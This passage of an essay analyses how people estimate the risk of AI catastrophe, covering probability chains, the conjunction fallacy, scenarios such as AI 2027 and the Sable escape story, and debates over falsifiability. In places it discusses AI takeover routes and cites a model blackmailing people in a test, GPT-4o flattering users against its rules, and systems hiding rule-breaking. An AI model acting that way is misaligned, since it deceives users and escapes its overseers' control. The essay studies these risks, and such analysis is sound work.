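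In the comments on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith says that people who don't split up a claim may not notice how many things have to happen for it to be true. They are already prone to the conjunction fallacy, which is judging a detailed story more probable than a simpler claim it entails. In the report itself, Carlsmith adds that some events really do require many things to happen, and that showing that one method is biased doesn't show that another is better.

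These problems have partial remedies. Someone can work out a separate chain for each route to the outcome and add the results, as Growiec and Prettner do for AI with bad goals and AI whose good goals go wrong. People can test the later numbers in a chain by asking what they would think if the earlier stages had all come true. For example, someone who gave Trump an even chance at the last stage could have imagined that he had already won the first five, and asked whether they would still give him only an even chance.

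### Bentham's Bulldog and Max Harms

A blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog used a chain in his review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and reached a much lower probability of disaster than Yudkowsky and Soares. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, wrote a long reply. The blogger's chain has five steps:

- Someone builds superintelligent agents (90%).
- Ordinary training fails to align them (30%).
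- More sophisticated alignment methods fail too (30%).
- People don't shut the AI down after a near miss (40%).
- The AI is able to kill or disempower everyone (80%).

The product is

0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 ≈ 0.026,

or 2.6%. Bentham's Bulldog doesn't find this reassuring. He calls it insane that anyone should face such odds, and thinks people are much more likely to die from a misaligned superintelligence than in a car crash.

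Bentham's Bulldog knew about the multiple-stage fallacy and denied committing it, because he had estimated each step on the assumption that the earlier protections had failed. He also thought his case differed from Silver's, because Trump would probably survive the remaining stages once he had survived three, whereas it was far from guaranteed that everyone would die even if AI turned out misaligned and gave no warning.

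Harms replied that people can say they are assuming the earlier failures and still not change their minds enough. If ordinary training had failed, alignment would probably be harder than Bentham's Bulldog now believes, so other methods would be more likely to fail as well. An AI that had defeated both might also be good at hiding its aims, which would make a near miss less likely. To illustrate, suppose these considerations raise the third number from 30% to 60% and the fourth from 40% to 70%. Then

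0.9 × 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8 ≈ 0.091,

or about 9%, three and a half times the original figure. Neither Harms nor Bentham's Bulldog proposed these numbers.

Correlation between the stages could also lower the risk. If ordinary training failed visibly, frightened companies might spend far more on other methods, and governments might be more willing to shut systems down. Anyone who says the stages are correlated therefore has to say in which direction, and to justify that by explaining what would cause the failures.

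Harms also listed routes to disaster that the chain leaves out. Someone might use an obedient superintelligence to commit an atrocity. Bentham's Bulldog himself puts the chance of this at 8%, three times the 2.6% his chain produces. A single rogue system might hold humanity hostage with a terrible weapon even if almost all the others were safe. People might also lose control gradually. Bentham's Bulldog had labeled the 2.6% as the risk from misalignment, so he hadn't forgotten misuse. But quoting it as his estimate of the danger from AI makes him sound far more optimistic than he is.

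Harms also objects to the first step, where Bentham's Bulldog gives a 10% chance that nobody ever builds superintelligence. That 10% includes the chance of a worldwide ban, and Harms thinks it is wrong to take comfort from a possible ban while deciding whether to support one. This is a good objection to using the figure to argue against a ban, but treating the first step as certain would raise the product only from 2.6% to 2.9%.

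The two men didn't always interpret a stage the same way. Bentham's Bulldog had described ordinary training as RLHF, a method in which people rate a system's answers. Harms took this literally and objected that future developers may not rely on RLHF. A reader pointed out that the term probably stood for present methods in general, and Harms acknowledged that much of his criticism might then not apply. When a stage is described this loosely, two people can give it very different probabilities without actually disagreeing.

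### Harms's hundred years

Long chains don't always make disaster look unlikely. Harms imagines someone reasoning that to survive a century of superintelligence, humanity has to survive it in 2026, then in 2027, and so on. Knowing little about any particular year, this person gives each a 99% chance, which sounds generous. But

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37,

which leaves a 63% chance that superintelligence kills everyone.

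The multiplication is correct, but using 99% for every year is a mistake. The probability for 2093 is conditional on humanity having already lived safely with superintelligence for 67 years, which would be good evidence that the systems were harmless or that people had learned to control them. If the risk started at 1% and fell by a tenth of its value each year, the total risk over the century would be about 10%.

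Bentham's Bulldog divides disaster into stages, while Harms's imaginary forecaster does the same with survival. In each case, modest doubt about every stage makes the final outcome look unlikely. An author can therefore make either outcome look unlikely by choosing which one to divide.

### Four ways to survive

The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, start with a very short argument: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. By "destroy" they mean killing everyone, nearly everyone, or leaving people unable to make meaningful choices. They then describe four ways in which humanity could survive the next few thousand years:

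- **Technical plateau:** Building extremely powerful AI proves too difficult.
- **Cultural plateau:** Humanity bans the research that would lead to it.
- **Alignment:** Powerful AI systems exist, but their goals keep them from destroying humanity.
- **Oversight:** People reliably detect and disable any system that wants to destroy humanity.

Cappelen and his co-authors compare humanity's chances of surviving AI to tossing up to four coins, each with its own bias. If the first lands heads, humanity survives. If it lands tails, humanity tosses the next, and four tails in a row mean destruction. With a 50% chance of heads each time, the probability of destruction is 6.25%. An optimist who gives each coin a 90% chance of heads gets 0.01%, while a pessimist who gives each 10% gets about 66%, 6,561 times as high. Cappelen and his co-authors think the optimist is unreasonable, and that on more moderate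 views it is hard to get the probability of destruction below about 5%.

The moderate figure depends heavily on how many even chances are multiplied together. Someone who gives each of the two premises in the short argument an even chance gets 25%. If the same person splits each premise into two survival stories and gives every story an even chance, the answer falls to 6.25%, even though they have learned nothing new about AI.

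In a footnote, Cappelen and colleagues say they will not focus on exactly how AI would destroy humanity, whether with military weapons, an engineered virus, gradual economic disempowerment or something else. Their chain lists four protections and treats destruction as certain once all four have failed. But a system whose goals permit destroying humanity, and which nobody can stop, might still leave people alone. The step from failed protections to destruction therefore needs a probability too. It is also the step where Sienicki and Sienicki wanted an explanation of why people couldn't survive or adapt.

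The philosopher Leonard Dung similarly objected that there may be other ways to survive, such as many AI systems keeping one another in check, so the method gives only an upper bound. Cappelen and colleagues accept this in principle but doubt that they have missed much. They compare their method to estimating whether a friend will come to a party by listing the obvious reasons to stay away, such as illness or a canceled babysitter. The comparison is too favorable to them, because we know from experience why people miss parties. Nobody has lived alongside AI far more powerful than humans, so it is much harder to know when the list of ways to survive is complete.

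Carlsmith's product is too low if he has missed ways for AI to cause a catastrophe, and the product in *AI Survival Stories* is too high if it omits ways to survive. Dung suggests using both kinds of estimate together. They would be true lower and upper bounds only if the probabilities in each chain were right, which nobody can guarantee.

Part of the case against oversight also resembles Harms's hundred-year example. Cappelen and his co-authors argue that small risks accumulate over thousands of years until disaster becomes likely. A constant risk of 0.1% a year gives a 63% chance of disaster over a thousand years. Unlike Harms's imaginary forecaster, they give a reason to think the risk would persist. They argue that developers would keep using each gain in safety to build more powerful systems, and that safety methods would sometimes lag behind. A critic can dispute this reason, but it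 is at least a claim about causes, which a bare figure of 99% does not provide.

### An exchange about a condition

In *Defending Alignment*, Rory Svarc accepts for the sake of argument that extremely powerful AI exists and asks why it would destroy humanity. He says conflicting goals are not enough, since countries have them and humanity is still here. To be believable, the prediction would need "a concrete mechanism" that leads from conflict to destruction. For countries, this might include nuclear weapons and the psychology of the leaders who control them.

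Cappelen and colleagues replied in December 2025 that they had never called alignment extremely unlikely. They claim only that, if extremely powerful AI is developed, alignment is less likely to succeed than an optimist would think. Svarc hadn't overlooked the condition, since he had described the claim as "explicitly conditional".

Readers could easily overlook the difference between a conditional probability and the probability of the whole chain, which would be another case of foreshortening. If each of the three steps has a 50% chance, alignment fails 50% of the time once extremely powerful AI exists, but the overall chance of getting powerful AI that isn't aligned is only 12.5%.

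Svarc and the paper mainly disagree about how much the paper needs to show. If it aims to persuade an optimist to lower their confidence from 90% to 80%, evidence that conflict is likely may be enough, even without a full mechanism. The paper also offers part of a mechanism. Countries restrain each other because each can do the other serious damage, and people might be unable to threaten a far more powerful AI in this way. This explains why people might be unable to prevent their destruction, but an AI would still need a reason to carry it out. Svarc's request for a full mechanism is fair if someone uses the chain to argue that destruction is the likely outcome.

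### What the final number leaves out

A final figure shows roughly how worried someone is. People who say 5% and 0.01% really do disagree, and either number is clearer than "a serious risk". But the figure doesn't show which steps in the chain someone thinks are likely. Suppose Ana thinks there is a 5% chance that anyone will build superintelligence, and that it would certainly kill everyone. Ben is certain that someone will build it, but thinks there is only a 5% chance that it would kill everyone. Both report 5%. If a company then announces that it has built superintelligence, Ana should go to 100% and Ben should stay at 5%. Before the announcement, Ana had good reason to support a ban, while Ben might have preferred to spend money on making the system safer.

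A precise figure can also conceal how much the author's method contributed to it. The 2026 forum post *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* starts from eleven claims, any one of which would supposedly block the path to doom. A year earlier, its author had worked through the same claims, reached 37.5%, and then reduced this to 3.38%, partly in deference to other people's opinions. In the new post, the chain gives 42.22%. The author combines this with the 0.88% that a panel of experienced forecasters gave for an AI catastrophe by 2050, counting the forecasters for 60%:

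0.88 + 0.4 × (42.22 − 0.88) ≈ 17.42.

Applying the new method to the old chain would have given about 15.5%, so changes to the estimates in the chain account for only about two points of the 14-point rise since the year before. The author acknowledges this and calls the 60% weight given to the forecasters "largely arbitrary". With the previous year's weight of 80%, the result would have been about 9%.

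Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports figures from well-known people that range from around 10% to 99.99%. One of them, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, gives 10% to 20% but says anyone who estimates such probabilities is making "a wild guess".

Some of the numbers in a chain are better supported than others, but the product doesn't show which. Carlsmith based his 65% for the first premise on several investigations into the pace of AI progress. He gave the sixth premise 95% and admitted that he hadn't thought about it very much. Readers who see the whole chain, rather than only the final 5%, can ask whether each step has a mechanism behind it or only a guess.

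## What does a detailed scenario add?

Carlsmith's chain has six premises and hardly any story. A scenario follows one pathway from beginning to end, often with dates, companies and characters, but gives few probabilities. People who find "AI might get out of control" too vague can follow a story in which one particular AI does so. But each added detail makes the whole story less probable, because more things have to happen, yet often makes it more believable to readers.

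### The forecasters in Istanbul

In July 1982 the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and such a suspension. The average estimate (a geometric mean) was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together.

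The invasion story can't be more probable than the bare prediction, because any year that fits the story also fits the prediction. Judging it more probable is the conjunction fallacy, which Tversky and Kahneman (1983) also found in students. One group estimated a 2.2% chance of a flood somewhere in North America drowning more than 1,000 people, while another estimated a 3.1% chance of an earthquake in California causing such a flood.

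They think stories that include a cause are especially misleading because people find it easier to judge how likely an effect is once its cause has happened. A diplomatic break would be quite believable if the Soviet Union invaded Poland, so people raise their estimate of the invasion and the break happening together, even though the invasion itself is unlikely. Nordmann made a similar complaint that people pay less attention to whether the "if" is likely once the "then" seems natural.

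Adding a motive to a story can also make it seem more likely. Tversky and Kahneman described a meek importer, Mr. P., who was under police investigation, and asked students to rank several possible findings by likelihood. Only 23% thought it more likely that he had killed an employee than that he was a drug addict. When the statement added that he did it to stop the employee from talking to the police, 50% ranked the killing as more likely. The added motive rules out revenge, self-defense and every other reason for the killing, so it can only lower the probability. Stories about AI often include a motive, such as avoiding being switched off, and a reader who had never thought of that motive may then find the story more likely.

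None of the forecasters in Istanbul contradicted themselves, since each saw only one version. The lower figure may also have been the less accurate one, because someone asked only about a diplomatic break may not have thought of Poland at all. A forecaster who reads the story and then raises their estimate of a break from any cause may have learned something, but it is a mistake to judge the whole story more likely than the break alone.

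Asking for counts instead of percentages makes people less likely to judge a specific case more common than the general case that includes it. When Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men had suffered a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had suffered one, 65% gave the second group the higher figure. When they asked how many men out of 100, only 25% did. A reader of an AI scenario could likewise imagine 100 futures in which somebody builds superintelligence, then count how many follow the scenario and how many reach the same ending by any route.

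### Why a list of dangers sounds worse

Authors can also add detail by listing several ways something could happen. This doesn't make the event less probable, because any one of them would be enough, but it can raise people's estimates of its probability. In one experiment, people put the chance that an American would die of natural causes at 58%. Others gave 18% for cancer, 22% for heart attack and 33% for other natural causes, which add up to 73%.

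Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed an explanation in *Support Theory* (1994). People attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different answers. If s(A) is the strength of the evidence that a description brings to mind, and B is the alternative, then

judged probability of A = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

Suppose "AI causes a catastrophe" brings to mind evidence with a strength of 1, and "AI doesn't cause a catastrophe" brings to mind evidence with a strength of 9. The judged probability of catastrophe is then 1/10, or 10%. A writer could change this judgment without providing any new evidence. If dividing the catastrophe into disease, war and famine raised its strength to 2, the probability would rise to 2/11, or about 18%. If listing the ways humanity might survive instead raised the strength of the alternative from 9 to 14, the probability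 would fall to 1/15, or about 7%.

In *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment* (1997), Koehler, Brenner and Tversky told 115 people that a student was definitely majoring in economics, political science, psychology or sociology, and asked for the probability of each. The four answers should have added up to 100%, but for 108 people they added up to more. The excess was larger when the student had taken a course that fits all four subjects, such as statistics, than when the course was French literature. When evidence fits every option, people raise their estimate of each one without lowering their estimates of the others enough.

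News that AI systems have become better at planning is evidence of this kind, because it makes a cyberattack, an engineered disease and a war started by AI all sound more likely. Unlike the probabilities for the four majors, the probabilities of these dangers don't have to add up to 100%, so all three may really have become more likely. But a reader who raises each estimate separately should check that they still believe the total.

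Listing the ways an event could happen doesn't always raise people's estimate of its likelihood. Redden and Frederick found in six studies (*Unpacking Unpacking*, 2011) that it often made the event seem less likely, especially if people could already think of the details easily. They suggest that a longer description feels less simple, and that people take this as a sign that the event is unlikely. When a list does raise someone's estimate, it may be correcting an oversight. The experiments show that people's answers are inconsistent, but they usually don't show which answer is closer to the truth.

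### A ladder on the fence

Stories are more useful against the claim that something can't happen. In 1957 the philosopher William Dray distinguished explanations of why an event had to happen from explanations of how it could have happened, which philosophers of science call "how-possibly" explanations. In his example, a baseball fan listening to the radio hears that a fielder has caught a ball that was about to hit a fence far above anyone's reach, and is baffled until somebody mentions a ladder on the fence. Learning about the ladder removes the reason for thinking the catch impossible, but it doesn't show that fielders often make catches this way.

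A scenario can do the same for AI. Someone may believe that a computer program could never hurt anyone because it has no body. A story in which the program earns money online and pays people to do things for it can refute that belief, even if the story is very unlikely. Tversky and Kahneman also accepted that scenarios can show that an outcome is feasible, but warned that they can be highly misleading as the main way of judging its probability.

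A detailed scenario has two limits. First, each step has to be possible given the steps before it, so if the AI gets past the hardest obstacle with an invented technology, the argument shifts to whether that technology is possible. Second, a believable story about an AI taking over the world doesn't show how often, if ever, that would happen. The baseball fan already knew that the fielder had caught the ball, so a possible explanation was nearly as good as a true one, but nobody has seen an AI take over the world.

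### What AI 2027 was meant to show

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the best-known AI scenario, describes a fictional company called OpenBrain that uses its AI systems to speed up its own AI research. The systems take over all the coding, then the research, and reach superintelligence within about a year. The story has two endings. In the "race" ending humanity dies, and in the "slowdown" ending things go better.

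Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, and his co-authors call the scenario their "best guess" and say their goal is "predictive accuracy". They wrote it one period at a time until they reached an ending, then threw it away and did it again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. They also call the task impossible, comparing it to predicting how a third world war in 2027 would go, and say they had to depict "one of many possible futures" to be concrete.

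Those two descriptions are compatible, because a best guess can still be improbable. In November 2025, they added a note saying that 2027 had been their most likely year for artificial general intelligence, but that their median dates were somewhat later. Suppose a forecaster gives 2027 a 20% chance, 2028 a 15% chance, and 2029 and 2030 a 10% chance each, and spreads the rest over later years. 2027 is the most likely year, but the forecaster still thinks there is an 80% chance that it will be some other year. The median is 2030, because that is when the total first passes 50%.

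Readers easily lose such qualifications. Semafor later summed up the scenario as a "gloomy prediction" that humanity won't make it if AI progress continues unchecked, without mentioning the other ending. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance read the scenario. A table of conditional probabilities would probably not have received that sort of attention. AI Futures Project made the status of its next scenario clearer from the start, describing *AI 2040*, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040, as "a recommendation, not a prediction".

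### How the predictions have done

A dated scenario is useful partly because people can grade it. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that measurable progress was at roughly 65% of the predicted pace and that most of the other predictions were on schedule. The best score on a test of fixing real software bugs was 74.5% in mid-2025, below the 85% that AI 2027 predicted. OpenAI's revenue was running at about $20 billion a year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The scenario put its leading company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but AI Futures Project judged the real lead to be no more than two months.

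Authors who grade their own work can be generous. One reader complained that the authors had counted a remark about companies updating their models "frequently" as correct without ever defining the word. But outside forecasters at FutureSearch, who had studied the authors' models and expected slower progress, say that the scenario felt far-fetched at the time but that many specific predictions now seem "scarily close".

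The scenario's writers pushed their dates back during 2025, then brought them forward in 2026. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported in April that Kokotajlo's median date for AI able to replace a company's human software engineers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The largest change came in November, after METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration came from AI itself. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) says that if this estimate is right, the acceleration is five months ahead of the scenario. Lifland and colleagues now expect that an AI that outperforms the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development.

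This is a good record for such a specific story, and anyone who dismissed it in 2025 as science fiction should take the authors' other forecasts more seriously. But the predictions that have come true so far are mostly about how capable AI systems are, how much money they earn and how much they speed up research. They concern the antecedent and give little information about whether a superintelligence would kill everyone.

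In April 2025, a reader might have given the story's technical predictions a 20% chance of being roughly right, and the deadly ending a 10% chance if they were. This made the probability of the whole story 2%. If the technical predictions all come true, that probability rises to 10%. But the reader's estimate of what superintelligence would do hasn't changed, and someone who had given the ending a 90% chance would have no reason to change that figure either.

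### Sable and the tiny machines

Nobody can grade the story of Sable in this way. In Yudkowsky and Soares's book, Sable is an AI that escapes from the company that trained it, acquires money and human helpers, and eventually causes human extinction. They offer the story only as an illustration, because they think the ending is easy to predict but how it would come about is not.

Sable is therefore best read as a how-possibly explanation. It helps readers who can't imagine how a program on a company's computers could threaten anyone outside the building. It gives much less support to the word "everyone" in the book's title, because one route that might work is little evidence of how often an AI would find one.

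Yudkowsky has long been wary of detail. In his blog post *Conjunction Fallacy*, he describes the study of forecasters and asks readers to think of their favorite futurist and count the details that person adds. This helps explain why he dislikes being asked exactly how AI would cause harm. Any specific route he gives is less probable than the general claim he believes, and critics may treat it as his whole argument.

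In earlier writing, Yudkowsky used nanotechnology as an example of how a superintelligence might win. It could design microscopic machines, get people to make the first ones without understanding their purpose, and use them to kill everyone at about the same time. In 2023 a physicist who blogs as titotal looked into the kind of machine Yudkowsky had mentioned and found that researchers had made very little practical progress towards it in decades. Titotal argued that even a brilliant AI couldn't work out how to build one by thinking alone, and would need a long series of laboratory experiments, many of which would fail.

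Defenders replied that the machines were only an example and that a superintelligence might choose another kind. They also pointed out that living cells are full of molecular machines, so such machines are clearly possible. But cells evolved over billions of years, which makes them poor evidence that anyone could invent an equivalent quickly and in secret. Titotal's criticism is strong against a sudden attack with this technology, but weaker against an AI that is patient or uses existing weapons.

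### What does rebutting one route prove?

A numerical example makes it easier to see what such a criticism should change. Let someone put the chance of catastrophe at 10% if superintelligence is built, and divide the ten percentage points by what would actually cause it:

| Pathway | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| An engineered disease | 2 |
| A war | 2 |
| A famine | 1 |
| Routes that nobody has described | 5 |

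If new defenses make an engineered disease harmless, the danger falls by at most two points, to 8%, and it falls that far only if nothing takes the disease's place. That's a reasonable assumption if the disease would have been an accident. But an AI that was trying to defeat humanity might start a war instead. If it would succeed some other way in half of the cases where the disease would have worked, the danger falls by only one point, to 9%.

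So a critic who refutes one story hasn't refuted the argument, as defenders usually reply. But this reply is limited because it relies on the five points for routes that nobody has described. Choosing five, rather than half a point or thirty, must depend on some belief about how easy it is to find a way to defeat humanity, and failed attempts to describe one are evidence about how easy it is.

Assume the world is equally likely to be one of two kinds. In a fragile world there are many workable routes, and the undescribed ones contribute 9 points. In a sturdy world there are few, and they contribute 1. The average is 5, as in the table. Now experts examine the three named routes. In a fragile world each has a 60% chance of surviving their scrutiny, and in a sturdy world a 10% chance. If all three fail, the probability that the world is fragile falls from 50% to

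(0.5 × 0.4³) / (0.5 × 0.4³ + 0.5 × 0.9³) ≈ 8%,

and the undescribed routes now contribute

(0.08 × 9) + (0.92 × 1) ≈ 1.6 points.

With the three named routes ruled out, the total probability of danger has dropped from 10% to 1.6%. A defender who only removed those routes and left the rest of the estimate unchanged would still put it at 5%.

The defender might object that people are bad at finding routes a superintelligence would see. If a named route has only a 20% chance of surviving scrutiny even in a fragile world, three failures barely distinguish the two worlds, and the remainder falls only to about 4.3 points. This position is legitimate, but someone who thinks human scenarios reveal so little about what a superintelligence could do should not expect a successful scenario to convince anyone of much either.

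Critics can make the opposite mistake and forget the scenarios that nobody has listed. In one experiment, car mechanics saw a diagram of the reasons why a car might not start and estimated how often each was to blame. When the experimenters left some reasons out, the mechanics should have moved all those cases into the category "other problems", but they moved only about half. People who weren't mechanics did much worse. A reader who has just seen three AI scenarios refuted may underestimate the unlisted ones in the same way, and nobody yet has experience with superintelligence comparable to a mechanic's experience with cars.

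### A map instead of a story

In October 2026, Sienicki and Sienicki tried to meet the demand for a mechanism without telling any single story. They describe broad classes of pathway:

- the failure of power, water and other essential services that depend on AI
- cyberattacks
- military escalation
- biological or chemical misuse
- economic and supply disruption
- the breakdown of reliable information
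- the concentration of power in a few hands

Several of these could also happen together and make each other harder to deal with. For example, a communications failure could slow the repair of the power grid.

The paper then describes several barriers that could prevent or limit a disaster if the danger begins with a system that has the wrong goals. Tests may reveal the problem before release. Limited permissions may keep the system away from anything important. Regulators may block its deployment, or the company may decide against it. If the system is already in use, somebody may notice the problem and stop it in time. Even after a catastrophe, enough people, knowledge and institutions may survive to rebuild. Some pathways avoid some of these barriers. For example, work on alignment alone wouldn't stop a terrorist who gets help from an obedient AI, because the AI doesn't need bad goals to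 help him.

To describe the whole danger, Sienicki and Sienicki multiply the probability of a catastrophe by the probability that humanity never recovers from it, then add the probability of a permanent loss that involves no catastrophe. They don't supply numbers. As an illustration, if a catastrophe has a 5% chance, people would recover from it in 90% of cases, and there is a 1% chance that they gradually and permanently lose control without one, the total is

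(0.05 × 0.10) + 0.01 = 1.5%.

Two thirds of the danger in this example comes from gradual loss of control, which a story about a plague or a war would leave out.

They also notice that the chance of recovery can be a misleading measure of safety. Suppose four of those five points are regional blackouts and shortages from which people nearly always recover, and the fifth is a disaster from which they recover 60% of the time. If better power grids prevented all the blackouts and shortages, the chance of recovering from a catastrophe would fall from 90% to 60%, even though everyone would be safer.

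A map like this is more useful than one scenario for deciding what to protect. A barrier that blocks several routes, such as limits on what an AI system can access, is useful even if nobody knows which route the system would take. The system also can't get around it as easily by changing its plan. But the paper doesn't satisfy a critic who wants to know how likely any of this is. Sienicki and Sienicki separate mechanisms that researchers have observed, plausible extensions of them, and outcomes that would end or permanently cripple humanity, and they leave the last group uncertain. For instance, network researchers have shown how a failure can spread between systems that depend on each other, but not how it would kill every survivor.

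A long list of pathways can also make the danger seem greater than a short one would, as support theory predicts, and a long list of barriers can make it seem smaller, as in the multiple-stage fallacy. Authors choose how many headings to put in either list, and that number doesn't indicate the size of the risk.

### Keeping the details secret

Sienicki and Sienicki deliberately leave out how anyone would carry out an attack. A convincing account of how an AI could kill millions of people might also help someone who wanted to do it, especially if it were detailed. Bostrom uses the term "information hazard" for true information that could do harm if it spread. Some people who worry about AI say they have specific scenarios in mind but don't publish them for this reason.

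Others reply that governments and AI companies will already have thought of most of these scenarios, and that hardly any other reader could act on them. That may be true of an AI that takes over a power grid, since few people have such an AI. The argument is much weaker for an engineered disease, where one capable reader might be enough to cause the harm.

Secrecy rightly makes the argument less persuasive, because listeners can't tell whether someone who says "I know a way, but I can't tell you" has a brilliant plan, a bad plan or no plan. Secrecy also distorts the public debate. If people hold back the scenarios they think would work, critics mostly examine vague scenarios and ones that wouldn't work. The failure of three published scenarios is then weaker evidence than the failure of three chosen at random, so the probability given to undescribed routes should fall by less than in the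 example above. But if defenders could use this excuse without limit, no number of failures would count against the argument.

Software companies have a partial solution to the risk of publishing dangerous details. A researcher who finds a dangerous flaw tells the company privately, the company confirms it, and the public learns that there is a problem before learning how to exploit it. Biologists or security experts could review a scenario in the same way and publish only their judgment of whether each step would work. Readers would have to trust the reviewers, so it would help if some reviewers had started out as sceptics.

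Much of the detail that readers need isn't dangerous. A government can require companies that sell DNA to screen their orders without publishing a recipe for a virus. AI 2027 includes a great deal of vivid detail about budgets, spies and political pressure without teaching anyone to build a weapon. The details worth keeping secret are mostly about the means of an attack, so people who doubt that an AI would have any reason to attack them can hear the whole case for the motive in public.

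## Can claims about future AI be tested now?

The case for a motive may be public, but it is hard to check because it concerns systems that nobody has built. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (November 2025), Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, the founders of the AI company Mechanize, make this their main objection to Yudkowsky and Soares's book. They accept that it would be unreasonable to demand a hostile superintelligence as evidence, but they think a prediction about superintelligence is credible only if it comes from a theory supported by evidence. They call a theory "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes no testable predictions about earlier systems.

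Barnett and colleagues also accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of fitting their theory to events afterwards. They say the two men did not foresee language models or predict that AI this capable would be easy to make friendly, and then said their theory had always been compatible with friendly models.

The book's online appendix offers some evidence of "alien drives", including a model that blackmailed people in a test, a chatbot that called itself MechaHitler, and models that flatter their users. Barnett and colleagues answer that these behaviors are rare and that people behave in all these ways too. They compare suspicion of friendly chatbots to suspicion of a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office. The cookies could be part of a poisoning plot, they say, but nobody should believe that without specific evidence. This comparison assumes part of what is in dispute. We trust the coworker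 because we have known thousands of people and hardly any were poisoners, but nobody has comparable experience with very capable AI.

### A truck on a frozen lake

Suppose a villager says, "If a loaded truck drives onto that lake, the ice will break." No truck has ever tried. Someone who calls his claim untestable could mean any of these:

- **Untestable in principle:** Nothing that could happen would count against it. Perhaps he says that the ice will break "in a deeper sense", even if the truck gets across.
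- **Not yet tested:** A truck would settle the matter, but none has come.
- **Tested and reinterpreted:** He used to say that even a snowmobile would fall through. One crossed safely, and now he says he only ever meant trucks.

The claim in the title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is testable in principle. It would be false if somebody built superintelligence and people were still thriving a century later. But the test could kill everyone, leaving nobody to record the result. Nobody has yet tested the claim as a whole.

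The charge of reinterpretation is about what particular people said before language models arrived. It matters whether Yudkowsky and Soares changed their claims or had always been too vague to be wrong, although Barnett and colleagues say it makes no difference. A failed prediction is evidence against a theory, while vagueness only keeps a theory from gaining support. Anyone making the charge should therefore quote a dated prediction that turned out wrong.

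### Why friendly chatbots settle so little

An observation supports one theory over another only if it was more likely under that theory. In terms of odds,

new odds = old odds × P(observation|theory 1) / P(observation|theory 2).

Suppose someone thinks two theories are equally likely. The first is that present training methods give AI systems goals that would be deadly in a superintelligence, and the second is that these methods give them decent goals. If today's chatbots would be 90% likely to seem friendly under the first theory and 99% likely under the second, then seeing friendly chatbots lowers the probability of the first theory only from 50% to about 48%. If they would be only 10% likely to seem friendly under the first theory, its probability would fall to about 9%.

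The dispute is about what the worried theory implies for weak systems. In *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, a point-by-point reply to the essay, S.K. says that no known model could take over or live independently of people, so a model would gain nothing by trying. The earlier comparison between a system's chance of success and what it can expect from cooperation rests on the same reasoning. A commenter on a forum copy of the essay adds that many arguments about AI are logical rather than empirical. He says that if he can think of a way for a model to deceive its trainers, he has reason to worry that a superhuman model could do it, even though present models can't.

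This reply is reasonable, but if both theories predict friendly chatbots, then chatbots can neither refute nor support the worried theory. People who accept the reply are left with roughly the probability they started with. *Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks* similarly says that much depends on a person's starting beliefs. It agrees with Barnett and colleagues that arguments for a high risk are unfalsifiable and have little empirical support, but points out that this doesn't make them wrong.

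S.K.'s point about takeover also applies to only part of the book. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that developers can't reliably train a system to want what they intend. If that is true of present methods, weak systems should already show signs of it. S.K. thinks they do, and cites OpenAI's GPT-4o, which flattered users against the company's own written rules and brought up spirals oddly often. Both sides treat this claim as testable but disagree about the result.

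Whether such drives are "alien" or "human" matters less than the essay suggests. Another commenter says a human who became superintelligent could also bring disaster, because people want different things and many are selfish.

Reassuring claims about future AI are also hard to test now. Barnett and colleagues expect developers to make AI safe as they did cars and planes, by releasing successive versions and fixing what goes wrong. They reject the book's sharp line between systems too weak to kill everyone and systems that can, and point to Microsoft, which nobody could easily shut down but which can't take over the world. They expect AI systems to pass through a similar stage, when people could learn from their failures. This argument is good if the failures at that stage are visible and resemble the later ones, but it is also a prediction about systems that nobody has built. Cotra (2026),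 in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, complains that AI companies also don't make standardized safety claims that anyone can "cleanly verify or falsify", and says there is no settled way to measure whether a system might try to escape human control.

### Testing a conditional in parts

The villagers can learn a lot without sending a truck onto the lake. They can find out whether anyone nearby owns a truck, which bears on the antecedent. They can drill a hole and measure the ice, which checks a step between the antecedent and the consequent. They can drive a car across, which tests a weaker version of the same mechanism. A car is better evidence than a skater because it puts much more weight on the ice.

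Researchers can test parts of a conditional argument about AI now. They can check the antecedent by measuring how quickly AI systems are improving. They can check the steps between the antecedent and the conclusion by finding out whether trained systems do things their developers have forbidden, whether they hide it, and how well they do against real defenses. A system that breaks a known rule to get a better score would show a weaker version of the mechanism, because it puts its goal ahead of what people want even though it isn't trying to take over the world.

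Someone still has to show that the cause is the same. If a car falls through because a hot spring has melted the ice near the shore, that is little evidence about what would happen to a truck in the middle of the lake. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to log cases of misbehavior and have the most serious ones investigated, ideally by independent researchers, to find out what motives were behind them and how training produced those motives. Such investigations would test the argument better than collecting more incidents would.

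### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI gave tens of thousands of AI agents a cybersecurity test. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through one particular flaw. By accident, perhaps 30 to 40% of the target programs could not be broken into this way, which left many agents with impossible tasks.

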